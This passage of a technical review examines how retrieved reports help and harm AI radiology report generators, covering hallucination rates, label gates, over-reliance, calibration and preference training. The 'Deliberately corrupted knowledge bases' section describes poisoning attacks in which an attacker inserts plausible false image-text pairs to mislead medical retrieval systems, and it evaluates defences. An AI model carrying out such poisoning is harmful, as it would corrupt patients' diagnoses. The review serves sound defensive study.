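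A simple calculation shows that the vote makes a large difference. Suppose a false finding appears in 20% of the reports that the retriever might return, and that the reports are independent. The table compares a generator that copies any finding it sees with one that copies only findings that appear in a majority of the retrieved reports. The last two columns apply the majority rule to true findings that appear in 70% or 30% of the reports.

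| Reports retrieved | False finding, copied from any report | False finding, by majority | True finding (70%), by majority | True finding (30%), by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% | 84% | 16% |
| 9 | 87% | 2% | 90% | 10% |

With voting, using more reports reduces false findings, but also loses some true findings that the retriever struggles to match. Lin and colleagues similarly found that precision rose steadily with more reports, while recall fell slightly. Removing the instructions that include the vote lowered F1 by 0.147 on a sample of 100 scans, more than removing either of the other two parts of the prompt they tested.

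Real reports aren't independent, though, because MonteRET chooses them using one classifier. A false prediction of pneumonia tends to bring in reports that mention pneumonia, and ten such reports would override a correct draft just as one would. In one difficult case, the system added an unsupported diagnosis of pneumonia or COVID-19. Lin and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including distorted anatomy and a bias towards common report patterns.

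Retrieval as a whole helped MonteRET greatly. Removing only retrieval cut recall by 0.256. MonteRET found 41% of the conditions in the reference reports, compared with about 7% for a similar system that lacked retrieval and some of the other new components. Four radiology residents compared drafts for 50 cases with the reference reports, without knowing which system wrote each draft, and rated MonteRET's errors as less severe.

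The main benefit seems to come from the classifier that predicts conditions. Retrieving reports by predicted condition helped a lot, while retrieving them by image similarity alone or by matching images to text helped little. None of these comparisons gave the language model the predicted conditions without the retrieved reports, so the reports may have added less than the predicted conditions used to find them. On 82 scans from another hospital, MonteRET's wording improved, but its clinical scores barely did.

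In LaB-RAG, the number of example reports made almost no difference to the findings. CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR was 0.524 with three examples, 0.524 with five and 0.523 with ten. All the examples have the same positive labels because of the filter, so the later ones repeat the diagnoses of the first few. The later examples did help with wording, raising BLEU-4 for impressions from 0.020 with three to 0.035 with ten.

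RA-RRG does not take a vote among the retrieved phrases, and each phrase is a separate claim about the patient. Lowering the selection threshold adds phrases that the retriever scores as less likely. Average F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.4, so the phrases added below that threshold did more harm than good.

A second image of the same patient is more useful because it can show something the first doesn't. In one RA-RRG example, the phrases retrieved for the frontal X-ray included "no pleural effusion", but those for the side view included the small effusions the radiologist described. The combined report mentioned the effusions but also kept "no pleural effusion". Its RadGraph F1 was 0.351, up from 0.205. The false hyperinflation and edema stayed in the report because nothing retrieved for the second view ruled them out.

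Adding a different kind of source can help for the same reason. *HeteroRAG* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combined old reports with documents such as textbooks, research articles and clinical guidelines. It tested how much each kind of source helped in answering questions about medical images, so the results may not carry over to report writing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

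| System | Radiology | Eye images | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without retrieval | 75.0 | 82.2 | 63.9 |
| HeteroRAG without documents | 74.2 | 79.1 | 53.9 |
| HeteroRAG without reports | 75.1 | 81.3 | 63.0 |
| Full HeteroRAG | 80.4 | 86.0 | 72.9 |

Neither source helped much alone, and reports alone gave worse results than no retrieval. Together they improved accuracy by about four to nine percentage points. The two may complement each other, since an old report describes a similar image and a textbook explains what the image's features mean. But HeteroRAG was trained with both sources, so if Chen and colleagues removed one only during testing, part of the drop in accuracy could be due to the model not being used to working with a single source.

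In the same study, good retrieved text didn't always help. Chen and colleagues gave several earlier methods the same reports, found by the same retriever. On the eye images, three of the four methods that use only reports scored 79.1% to 79.5%, below the original model's 80.8% without retrieval. HeteroRAG may have learned to be more selective because its training included examples that the model had answered correctly by itself but incorrectly with the retrieved text.

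For report writing on MIMIC-CXR, every method that used retrieval beat the original model. RaTEScore, which compares the medical terms in two reports, was 53.3 without retrieval, 56.1 for the best method that retrieved only documents, 57.8 for the best that retrieved only reports, and 60.7 for HeteroRAG. These methods also differ in their training, so the gaps between their scores don't measure the value of the sources themselves.

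## Experiments that supply wrong reports

In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) took 100 MIMIC-CXR studies and varied only the retrieved reports. Their generator was LLaVA-1.5 without medical fine-tuning. For each X-ray, it produced one draft from the image alone, one with the reports of the three most similar studies, and one with three deliberately mismatched reports that shared no disease label with the patient's own. BioMedCLIP, a contrastive model for biomedical images and text, selected the similar studies from a pool of 400 that excluded the test patients. CheXbert labelled the drafts, the reference reports and the retrieved reports.

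| Retrieved reports | Drafts with an unsupported finding | Drafts with a retrieval-induced hallucination | Drafts with an omission | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0% | 80% | 0.201 |
| Most similar | 80% | 76% | 74% | 0.402 |
| Mismatched | 98% | 98% | 78% | 0.043 |

Ordinary retrieval doubled F1, but it raised the share of drafts with an unsupported finding from about a third to four-fifths. With mismatched reports, nearly every draft described a disease or device that the radiologist had not reported, and F1 fell to about a fifth of the image-only score.

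Idoko and colleagues take the omission rates to mean that LLaVA missed most of the findings regardless of what it received. The rates are more likely the share of drafts that missed at least one finding. A generator that found only 26% of the findings would need a precision of 89% to reach an F1 of 0.402, which is impossible when 80% of its drafts contain a false finding.

### How F1 can double while false findings multiply

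F1 is twice the number of correct findings, divided by the number of findings in the drafts plus the number in the references. Suppose that the reference reports for ten X-rays contain 20 findings in total. These invented counts give roughly the F1 scores in the experiment:

| Retrieved reports | Correct findings | Unsupported findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Most similar | 9 | 16 | 0.40 |
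| Mismatched | 1 | 25 | 0.04 |

The generator writes very little from the image alone, so its score is low mainly because it omits findings. Adding similar reports produces six more correct findings and twelve more false ones, but F1 still nearly doubles. In 55 of the 100 studies in the real experiment, ordinary retrieval recovered a true finding that the image-only draft had missed.

The benefit and the harm also affect different patients. A patient with a normal X-ray has no disease for the retrieved reports to help detect, so any disease they add to the generated report is an error.

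### Word-for-word copying

Idoko and colleagues estimated how much of the overlap was coincidence by comparing the image-only drafts with the reports the retriever would have supplied. In 18% of cases, an unsupported finding in the draft also appeared in those unseen reports.

This is probably too low a baseline for the other drafts, because the image-only drafts contained fewer false findings that could match. Of the 32 image-only drafts with a false finding, 18 matched by coincidence. If the drafts written with similar reports matched at the same rate, the overlap would be 45%, still well below the observed 76%.

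The drafts' wording is stronger evidence of copying. With similar reports, 95% of drafts contained at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the patient's own. With mismatched reports, all drafts did, and without retrieval none did. The longest copied run had a median length of 17 words and a maximum of 70. The 95% figure isn't an error rate, because copied sentences can happen to be true of the new patient.

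Many of the copied details could be true of the new patient only by coincidence. LLaVA copied descriptions of another patient's central line, including the position of its tip, and of a goitre "as seen on prior CT". It also copied "right breast is absent", which describes another patient's surgical history. CheXbert has no label for a goitre or a missing breast, so the rates in the table leave out such errors.

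### Rates of retrieval and copying

The earlier equation applies to a single finding. For a whole draft, let *r* be the chance that the retrieved reports contain at least one unsupported finding, and *c* the chance that at least one of those findings then appears in the draft. With ordinary retrieval, *r* × *c* = 0.76. Another 4% of drafts contained unsupported findings, but none that matched the retrieved reports.

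Idoko and colleagues don't report *r* for all the patients, but they give a close equivalent for the 28 whose X-rays showed no disease. The retriever returned at least one abnormal report for 24 of them (86%). If *r* was also 0.86 for the other patients, *c* was about 0.89. Subtracting the 18% coincidental overlap lowers *c* to about 0.68. With mismatched reports, *r* × *c* was 0.98, so *r* and *c* must each have been at least 0.98.

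With a copying rate this high, the generated report depends heavily on which reports are retrieved. Retrieval was poor: on average, only 27% of the labels in the retrieved reports were true of the patient. Idoko and colleagues conclude that image similarity depends mainly on anatomy and on how the X-ray was taken, so a normal X-ray is often rated as similar to an abnormal one.

The result for normal X-rays, though, is partly due to retrieving three reports, any of which could be abnormal. If 28% of the pool was normal, as in the test set, three reports drawn at random would all be normal only 2% of the time. The retriever's three reports were all normal for 14% of the normal X-rays, and its closest report was normal for 13 of the 28 (46%), so the embeddings did carry some information about disease.

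### Similarity as a poor predictor of harm

Closer matches did not consistently lead to fewer retrieval-induced hallucinations. Idoko and colleagues split the 100 studies into quarters by the similarity of the top match. From the least similar quarter to the most similar, 80%, 80%, 60% and 84% of drafts contained these hallucinations. The average similarity was 0.944 where retrieval had caused a false finding and 0.941 where it had not.

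They attribute this to the narrow range of the scores, from 0.860 to 0.979, but the problem is that the order of the scores doesn't follow the risk. A narrow range alone would not make the scores useless, since a threshold can separate 0.93 from 0.95 as easily as 0.3 from 0.5.

*Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a more convincing reason in chest CT. In the embeddings from CT-CLIP, a contrastive model for CT scans, two of the 512 directions accounted for 90% of the variation between scans. A classifier using only those two was barely better than guessing at detecting 18 abnormalities, with an average AUC of 0.552. One using the half of the directions with the least variation reached 0.746. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the directions that vary most, so two scans can score as very similar but show different diseases.

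When another CT model's embeddings were used to find the ten scans nearest to a new scan, the average overlap between their lung abnormalities and those of the new scan was 0.351. The best ten scans in the collection would have given 0.992. As in FactMM-RAG's oracle test, better matches were available, but the search did not find them.

The CT results come from different models, so they don't prove that BioMedCLIP has the same flaw. With only 25 studies in each quarter, the X-ray experiment could also have missed a modest relationship. Its abstract's claim that similarity-based gates "cannot work" is therefore too strong, though a similarity cut-off would have achieved little in this system.

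### A gate based on diagnoses

Idoko and colleagues then simulated several gates, which are rules for discarding retrieved reports before the generator receives them. One type keeps a report only if its labels overlap enough with the patient's. The overlap is the number of shared labels divided by the number that appear in either set.

| Reports kept | Average number kept | Unsupported findings in them | Patient's findings covered | Normal patients with no abnormal report |
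|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.00 | 2.18 | 60% | 4 of 28 |
| Most similar only | 1.00 | 0.99 | 33% | 13 of 28 |
| Overlap of at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 60% | 28 of 28 |
| Overlap of at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 47% | 28 of 28 |
| No labels beyond the patient's own | 1.28 | 0.00 | 27% | 28 of 28 |

The threshold of 0.2 removed 61% of the unsupported findings and left coverage unchanged. In the abstract, Idoko and colleagues attribute this to "predicted pathology agreement", but the simulation used each patient's true labels, which a deployed system would not have. They acknowledge this in the body of the paper. When they used labels from LLaVA's own image-only draft instead, coverage fell to 16% because that draft missed so much. They generated no drafts from the gated reports, so the 61% refers to what the generator would have received.

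Even with perfect labels, some of these results follow from the definition of the gate. An abnormal report shares no labels with a patient who has no disease, so the gate was bound to protect all 28 normal patients. Removing reports that share no label with the patient can't reduce coverage, because they contribute nothing to it. A report with one matching label passes the 0.2 threshold unless it and the patient have more than five distinct labels in total. The unchanged coverage is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a gate can separate useful reports from harmful ones.

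The label gate at the 0.4 threshold is better compared with the single most similar report, because both keep about one report per patient. The gate leaves about a third as many unsupported findings and covers more of the true ones.

For the woman with the small left effusion, a gate can still let through the old report that mentions both an effusion and an enlarged heart. That report shares one of its two labels with her X-ray, and this overlap of 0.5 passes both thresholds, so the mention of an enlarged heart gets through too. Only the strictest gate would remove the report, and that gate covers little more than a quarter of the patients' findings.

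LaB-RAG's label filter is a working gate of this strict kind, and it depends on classifiers that often fail on rarer conditions. CLarGen, a chest CT system that Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, uses predicted labels more flexibly. A classifier estimates the probability *p*ᵢ of each of 18 conditions, and the system ranks old reports by the average of their cosine similarity to the scan and this agreement score:

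Σ *p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ − Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ / Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if the old report has condition *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The first term rewards likely findings and the second penalises unlikely ones. Another rule favours reports that cover predicted conditions missing from the reports already chosen.

The penalty for a false finding can be small. Suppose the classifier gives an effusion a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 17 conditions 0.05. An old report of an effusion alone scores 0.51, and one that also has an enlarged heart scores 0.48. Averaging these scores with cosine similarity halves the difference, so the false enlarged heart lowers the ranking score by 0.015. A slightly better match between the scan and the text would offset this.

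CLarGen still had a much higher macro-F1 than CT-CHAT, a generator without retrieval (0.486 against 0.189). The gain came from higher recall (0.646 against 0.164), while precision was lower (0.405 against 0.493). Maye-Lasserre and colleagues didn't count how many of the false findings came from the retrieved reports. The language model that writes CLarGen's reports doesn't receive the scan.

### Specialised and newer models

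The 76% rate may not hold for other systems, mainly because the generator, LLaVA-1.5, is old and was not trained for radiology. A model that can't interpret an X-ray can base its report on little besides the text. The 400 pool studies came from only 99 patients and the 100 test studies from 27, so many of the cases are not independent of each other. A larger pool might also offer better matches.

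Automatic labels add further uncertainty. Idoko and colleagues counted uncertain mentions as negative, so if the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia" and the draft stated pneumonia, the finding counted as unsupported. No radiologist checked the drafts.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) included the same model in a larger comparison. They gave each model a chest X-ray with its clinical text and asked whether the X-ray was normal or abnormal. They then replaced the text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, or replaced the image and kept the text. The test set had 1,000 MIMIC-CXR studies, half normal and half abnormal.

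| Model | Original pair | Text replaced | Image replaced | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 68% |

LLaVA-1.5 did no better than a coin toss when given only the image, which supports the suspicion that it copied reports because it couldn't interpret the X-rays. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with images and still followed the wrong text almost as closely. Medical training helped only a little. Replacing the text reduced accuracy from 76% to 28% for MedGemma, Google's medical model, and from 79% to 26% for its successor, MedGemma 1.5.

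The newer models were much better at ignoring text that was merely irrelevant. When Restrepo and colleagues added five unrelated reports, such as those for a knee X-ray or a brain scan, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA-1.5 but only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5. The errors of a retriever trained on chest X-rays tend to be more dangerous than irrelevant text, because the wrong reports it returns are still plausible chest reports.

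In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) used a more detailed task, in which ten models chose one of 12 labels for an X-ray. A radiologist prepared 240 cases and rewrote text about each patient to suggest a particular wrong finding. The table shows results averaged over the models, counting only the cases that each model had answered correctly from the image alone. As a control, the last column gives the share of answers that became wrong when the text was genuine.

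| Type of text | Answers that became wrong | Of those, share that matched the suggested finding | Became wrong with genuine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 78.1% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Earlier report on the same patient | 60.9% | 64.7% | 28.1% |
| Reason for the exam | 45.6% | 64.2% | 31.3% |

Most of the wrong answers matched the suggestion, so the text must have led the models toward that answer, not just made them less accurate. Misleading images had no such effect. An earlier X-ray from a different patient changed 35.7% of correct answers, but only 18.0% of the new answers matched the finding in that image.

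Over all 240 cases, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 30.4% with the image alone to 15.4% with a misleading earlier report. NV-Reason-CXR, a small model built for chest X-rays, had the smallest drop in this comparison, from 35.8% to 27.1%, but the accuracy of MedGemma 1.5, the other medical model, fell from 31.7% to 13.3%.

These accuracies are so low that some of the initially correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which might change with any change to the input. The models also could not decline to pick a label. In a small trial with GPT-5.5, a prompt that mentioned possible conflicts reduced the number of changed answers.

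Neither study involved writing reports, and both supplied misleading text in place of the patient's own records. A model has more reason to rely on such text than on a report identified as another patient's. The studies are good evidence that newer models still favour text over images, but they don't measure how often retrieval causes those models to hallucinate.

The closest test with a specialised report generator had a much milder result. Liang and colleagues built AdaRAG-CT, which writes chest CT reports and can request retrieved sentences while writing. When it does, the system finds three sentences and the generator rewrites the sentence it was working on. In training, 70% of the reports came with sentences found using the correct text and 30% with the results of an ordinary search, so the training included some imperfect retrieval.

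With its normal retrieval, AdaRAG-CT had a clinical F1 of 0.480 over 18 abnormalities. The score fell to 0.462 when the model was given either random sentences from other reports or sentences about abnormalities in the wrong organ, the same score as with retrieval switched off. Wrong text therefore removed the benefit of retrieval but did no further measurable harm.

This was an easier test than the one given to LLaVA. The generator requested text only 1.48 times per report on average, and not at all for 22% of the reports. Many of the random sentences would have been harmless statements about normal anatomy, and a sentence about the heart is easy to ignore when the generator is describing the lungs. Liang and colleagues didn't supply false findings about the organ being described or trace individual errors to the retrieved sentences. Still, the result shows that a generator doesn't inevitably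 copy nearly all the text it receives if it can use the image and was trained with imperfect text.

Retrieved reports can interfere with generation even when they are correct. *MammoWise* (2026) tested retrieval for mammography reports and found that examples improved word-overlap scores on one collection but lowered them on another, where the reports were short and closely tied to their images. One proposed explanation is that using several examples at once reduced the image's influence on the output, but a harmless change of style could also have lowered the scores.

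### Deliberately corrupted knowledge bases

In the experiments so far, the wrong reports were genuine reports about other patients. Someone could also insert false entries on purpose. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* for writing reports, answering questions about chest X-rays and classifying pathology images.

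The researchers assumed an attacker who could add image-text pairs to the knowledge base, making up less than 1% of its entries, and who had a representative sample of its contents. The attacker couldn't change the model and didn't know which images doctors would submit. The false entries were clinically plausible and designed to come up often in searches.

The attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78% across all the tasks. The table shows the results for report writing with one of the three retrievers, scored for factual consistency by several language models.

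| Generator | IU X-ray, clean | IU X-ray, corrupted | MIMIC-CXR, clean | MIMIC-CXR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 74.4% | 31.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5 | 84.8% | 81.7% | 54.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | 79.8% | 41.2% | 38.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2% | 72.5% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| LLaVA-Med | 84.8% | 68.4% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

Most of the losses are between two and six percentage points, averaged over all the test images, including those for which the retriever returned only genuine entries. When the single retrieved entry was false, GPT-5 scored 69.4% on IU X-ray and 27.8% on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 61.1% and 33.3% without retrieval. On MIMIC-CXR, a false entry seems to have been worse than none. The comparison is rough, because the images matched with false entries may have been harder or easier than the rest, and Yang and colleagues don't give clean scores for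 the same images.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested heavier corruption in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, but only for answering questions about chest X-rays. Their attacker has no access to the model and adds false image-text pairs through the knowledge base's routine updates. At the heaviest setting, 35% corruption of both text and images, LLaVA-Med's F1 fell from 79.0 to 51.4 on IU X-ray and from 91.5 to 74.9 on MIMIC-CXR. Without any retrieval, it scored 58.0 and 88.4, so the model did worse with the corrupted knowledge base than with none. Most hospitals would notice corruption on that scale, however.

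*Medusa* (2025) manipulates the submitted image instead of the knowledge base and affects both report writing and diagnosis. *MPIB* (2026), a test of text-only medical questions, includes false "updates" in the retrieved evidence.

Yang and colleagues tried seven automatic defences. Some screened the knowledge base before retrieval for unusual groups of images or texts, or for mismatched image-text pairs. Others acted during retrieval and discarded outliers and entries with odd wording or very high or very low similarity scores. With no defence, 75.9% of the IU X-ray searches returned at least one false entry in the top five results. Checking that image and text matched reduced this to 57.9%, and the other six defences left it between 70% and 76%. The researchers measured only whether false entries were retrieved, so the effect of these defences on the reports is unknown.

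Two doctoral candidates in medicine did not do much better when they looked for altered texts in sets of 200. Their average F1 was 0.49 when a set contained 20 altered texts and 0.09 when it contained two. A low score is hard to avoid with only two texts to find, because even a few false alarms lower F1 sharply. The altered texts were also plausible, so a reader would need the image to notice, for example, that a report describes a moderate effusion where the original described a large one.

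Zuo and colleagues recommend checking new entries automatically, keeping signed records of each entry's source, and being able to restore an earlier version of the knowledge base. They didn't test these measures. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) proposes a judge that decides for each question whether to use the retrieved evidence, but its benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions without images.

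Checking text against established medical facts has worked in a related setting. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Alber and colleagues made 0.001% of a language model's training data false, which increased harmful answers by 4.8%. A screen based on a medical knowledge graph then detected harmful answers with an F1 of 85.7%. Such a screen suits general claims, such as which drug treats a disease, but it would probably miss a falsely reported effusion because a graph of medical facts doesn't show whether a particular patient has one.

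## Errors caused by trusting retrieved text, and training against them

Some generators read an X-ray correctly but change their answer when they also receive another patient's report. Suppose a physician asks whether a woman with a small left effusion also has an enlarged heart. The model answers no from her X-ray alone, but yes when it also receives another patient's old report that mentions an enlarged heart. This error, called over-reliance, is following retrieved text that contradicts the image or the model's own correct answer.

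### Counting the answers that retrieval breaks

To measure over-reliance, researchers ask the model each question twice, first without retrieved text and then with it, and count the answers that change from right to wrong. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *RULE* with LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA. GPT-4 wrote the yes-or-no questions from radiologists' reports in IU X-ray and MIMIC-CXR, and from the reports in Harvard-FairVLMed, a collection of eye photographs.

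Over-reliance accounted for 47.42% of the wrong answers, not of all answers, on IU X-ray, 47.44% on FairVLMed and 58.69% on MIMIC-CXR. The last two columns give shares of all questions, calculated using the model's accuracy with and without plain retrieval, as reported in the paper. These shares are correct only if the accuracy figures describe the same runs.

| Collection | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
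|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU X-ray | 75.5% | 77.2% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| FairVLMed | 63.0% | 66.2% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 75.8% | 67.4% | 19.2% | 10.7% |

The over-reliance share is almost the same on IU X-ray and FairVLMed, but retrieval changed about 50% more answers from right to wrong on FairVLMed than on IU X-ray. On MIMIC-CXR, it made nearly two right answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected.

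These estimates may be too low. Xia and colleagues ran the same comparison on separate questions to collect training material. In that comparison, retrieval changed 23% of the answers from correct to incorrect on IU X-ray, 36% on FairVLMed and 22% on MIMIC-CXR.

Some answers break for reasons other than trust in the retrieved text. Xia and colleagues suggest that the long MIMIC-CXR reports confused the model. Some models also change their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. Restrepo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 the same questions in four equivalent wordings, and the agreement between its answers was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A control with irrelevant text of the same length would show how many answers change for such reasons.

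The retrieved text may also be irrelevant to the question. *Enhancing RAG-based Medical VQA with Gated Multimodal Representations* (2026) points out that RULE searches mainly by image, so for a given image it retrieves the same reports whether the question is about the heart or the ribs.

### Right answers from the wrong image

In *MMed-RAG*, the paper on the same group's next system, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a different test. They replaced each eye photograph with an unrelated, heavily noised one and kept the cases that LLaVA-Med then got wrong. When they added reports retrieved with the original photograph, the model answered 55.08% of these cases correctly, although it still had the wrong image. They call this percentage the copy-reference rate.

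The test shows that text alone can determine the answer, but the 55.08% figure is hard to interpret. On a yes-or-no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, so the figure also includes changes unrelated to the reports' content. Reports from a random patient would have made a useful control. The model also may have been right to use the text, because the image was almost pure noise, the text came from a search with the right photograph, and the model had no way to answer that the image was unreadable.

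The MMed-RAG paper also reports an over-reliance rate of 43.31%, but defines it in two ways. The main text first defines it as the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. The appendix defines it, as RULE does, as the share of all wrong answers that were originally correct. Given LLaVA-Med's accuracy of 63.0% on these photographs, the first definition would mean that retrieval turned 27% of all answers from correct to wrong. The second would mean about 15%, given RULE's accuracy for plain retrieval.

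The appendix is probably right. If retrieval had turned 27% of the answers from right to wrong and accuracy had still risen to 66%, it would have had to correct more than four-fifths of the initially wrong answers.

GPT-4o did much better on both tests, with a copy-reference rate of 12.54% and an over-reliance rate of 24.80%. Two other medical models, Med-Flamingo and miniGPT-Med, had copy-reference rates close to LLaVA-Med's.

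### Choosing how many reports to retrieve

RULE has two remedies. One chooses the number of retrieved reports, *k*, by a statistical test that comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. The system answers *n* calibration questions with each candidate *k*, and *R* is the share it gets wrong. For each candidate, the test asks how surprising such a low *R* would be if the true error rate were above a chosen limit *α*. When *R* is below *α*, the p-value is the smaller of

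exp(−*n* × *h*) and *e* × P(Binomial(*n*, *α*) ≤ *nR*, rounded up)

where *h* = *R* log(*R*/*α*) + (1 − *R*) log((1 − *R*)/(1 − *α*)) and *e* is 2.718. The binomial term is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly *α*. A candidate passes if its p-value is no higher than the tolerance *δ* divided by the number of candidates. This division, the Bonferroni correction, allows for the fact that testing several candidates gives luck several chances.

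For example, suppose there are 500 questions, a limit of 0.2, a tolerance of 0.1 and five candidate numbers of reports (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9). Each p-value must be at most 0.1/5 = 0.02.

| Observed error rate | Wrong answers | Exponential bound | Binomial bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 75 | 0.015 | 0.007 | Pass |
| 0.17 | 85 | 0.23 | 0.14 | Fail |

An error rate of 0.17 is below the limit, but it could too easily be due to chance. A candidate can make at most 78 errors and still pass.

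The calibration guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every passing candidate has a true error rate of at most *α*. In the example, if researchers repeated the calibration many times with fresh questions, no more than 10% of the repetitions would pass a candidate with a true error rate above 20%. The researchers can use any passing candidate, including the one that did best on the calibration questions.

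This holds only if the calibration questions are independent and come from the same distribution as the questions the system will face later. RULE's questions aren't independent, because its MIMIC-CXR test set has 3,470 questions about 700 images, or about five per image, and a model that misreads an image may get several of its questions wrong. In the extreme case, if the five answers about each image are always all right or all wrong, 500 questions carry only as much information as 100. An error rate of 0.15 would then have a p-value of about 0.35, far too high to pass the test.

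The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a system that does well on common findings could meet a 20% limit even if it missed most fractures. The guarantee covers single answers, whereas a report contains many statements. If each statement had a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with ten statements would be entirely correct only about 20% of the time.

Calibration raised accuracy on MIMIC-CXR from 67.4% with plain retrieval to 76.5%, but the model had scored 75.8% with no retrieval, so most of the gain came from undoing the harm done by plain retrieval. The gain over no retrieval was larger on FairVLMed, where accuracy rose from 63.0% to 80.6%. With an error rate of 23.5% on MIMIC-CXR, probably no candidate would have passed a limit of 20%. When no candidate passes, the guarantee does not apply, and it is sensible to retrieve nothing or find a better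 model.

### What the guarantee is worth after an update

Hospitals add reports to their archives every day. If a hospital calibrates RULE in January and then adds a year of new reports to the knowledge base, the retriever returns different text, so the January guarantee on the error rate no longer applies, even if the patients are just the same as before. The new error rate may be higher or lower. The guarantee also stops applying if engineers retrain the retriever or the generator after calibration.

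A change in the patients breaks the guarantee too. In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) make this point about earlier guarantees of this type and derive one that allows for a limited change in the cases, though the bound loosens as the change grows. Using it requires knowing how large the change might be, which is difficult before the new patients arrive. They tested it only on text. Their system also produces several outputs, and a typical measure of risk in their framework uses the one closest to the reference. A physician who receives a single draft doesn't have that advantage.

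The straightforward solution is to recalibrate after every update, with new questions that someone has checked, but each recalibration adds another chance of a false guarantee. If a hospital recalibrates monthly with a tolerance of 0.1, and each calibration independently has the full 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one false guarantee in a year is 72%. To keep the yearly chance at 10%, the hospital would have to divide the tolerance by 12. With five candidates, the p-value would then have to be below 0.0017, and the observed error rate of 0.15 that passed in the example would fail.

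Recalibration would also miss a small number of harmful entries. If someone inserts false reports that affect one question in a hundred, the average error rate barely changes.

### Cutting off the list where similarity drops

MMed-RAG varies the number of retrieved reports from image to image instead of using a fixed *k*. It ranks the reports by similarity, *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on, and computes log(*S*ᵢ/*S*ᵢ₊₁) for each neighbouring pair. Where this value exceeds a threshold, the system discards every report after the *i*th. With invented similarities of 0.95, 0.94, 0.80 and 0.79 and a threshold of 0.1, the drop from 0.94 to 0.80 gives 0.16, so the system keeps the first two reports.

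This rule always keeps the top report, however bad it is. If the two closest reports for the woman's X-ray both mention an enlarged heart, it keeps both. Idoko and colleagues found that similarity did not predict which patients retrieval would harm, so there is little reason to expect a drop in similarity to mark where reports become harmful.

Idoko and colleagues' result doesn't refute MMed-RAG's rule outright, because they compared top similarity scores between patients, while the rule depends on a gap between scores within one patient's list. The two systems also use different retrievers. MMed-RAG's ranked the matching report first for 45.6% of radiology images, against 15.7% for BioMedCLIP, which Idoko and colleagues used. Its scores may well be more informative, although recognising a patient's own report isn't the same as finding another patient with the same disease.

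Adding the cut-off improved MMed-RAG's results. On IU X-ray, the average of three word-overlap scores for reports rose from 13.2 to 17.9, and the average score for questions rose from 77.1 to 79.6. The cut-off therefore seems to remove some unhelpful text, but these averages don't measure whether it removes false findings. Nobody has checked whether the reports it discards are more harmful than the ones it keeps.

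### Training on pairs of answers

RULE's other remedy changes the generator. Xia and colleagues collected the questions that LLaVA-Med answered correctly alone but incorrectly with retrieved text. For each question, they paired the correct answer, as the preferred one, with the misled answer, as the rejected one. This gave 1,579 pairs for IU X-ray, 2,259 for FairVLMed and 1,106 for MIMIC-CXR. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Other researchers used the same method and loss to discourage references to prior exams, with the edited report as the preferred output and the original report as the rejected one.

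Training only on such pairs could teach a model to ignore retrieved text even when it is right. In terms of the earlier equation, it lowers the copying rate *c* for false findings, but it may also lower the rate at which the model picks up true ones. MMed-RAG therefore uses three kinds of pairs:

| Purpose | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use the image | Correct, with the right image and retrieved text | Correct, with a noisy unrelated image and the same text |
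| Use helpful text | Correct, with retrieved text | Wrong, without it |
| Resist misleading text | Correct, without retrieved text | Wrong, with it |

In the pairs that teach the model to use the image, both answers may be the same word, and only the image differs. The loss makes this possible because it uses the noisy image to compute Δ, the change in log-probability, for the rejected answer:

−log *σ*( *β* [ Δ(preferred answer, right image) − Δ(rejected answer, noisy image) ] )

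If the woman's heart is normal, training makes "no" more likely with her own X-ray and less likely with a noisy image, although the retrieved text is the same. As a side effect, the model learns to contradict the text when it can't read the image, because making "no" less likely on a yes-or-no question makes "yes" more likely. Letting the model answer that the image is unreadable would make more sense.

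Xia and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that training on these pairs increases the weight of the image in a model that initially gives it too little. They define the weight as the average squared change in an answer's log-probability for a small change in the image. The trained model's answers therefore depend more on the image, but the model may still misread it.

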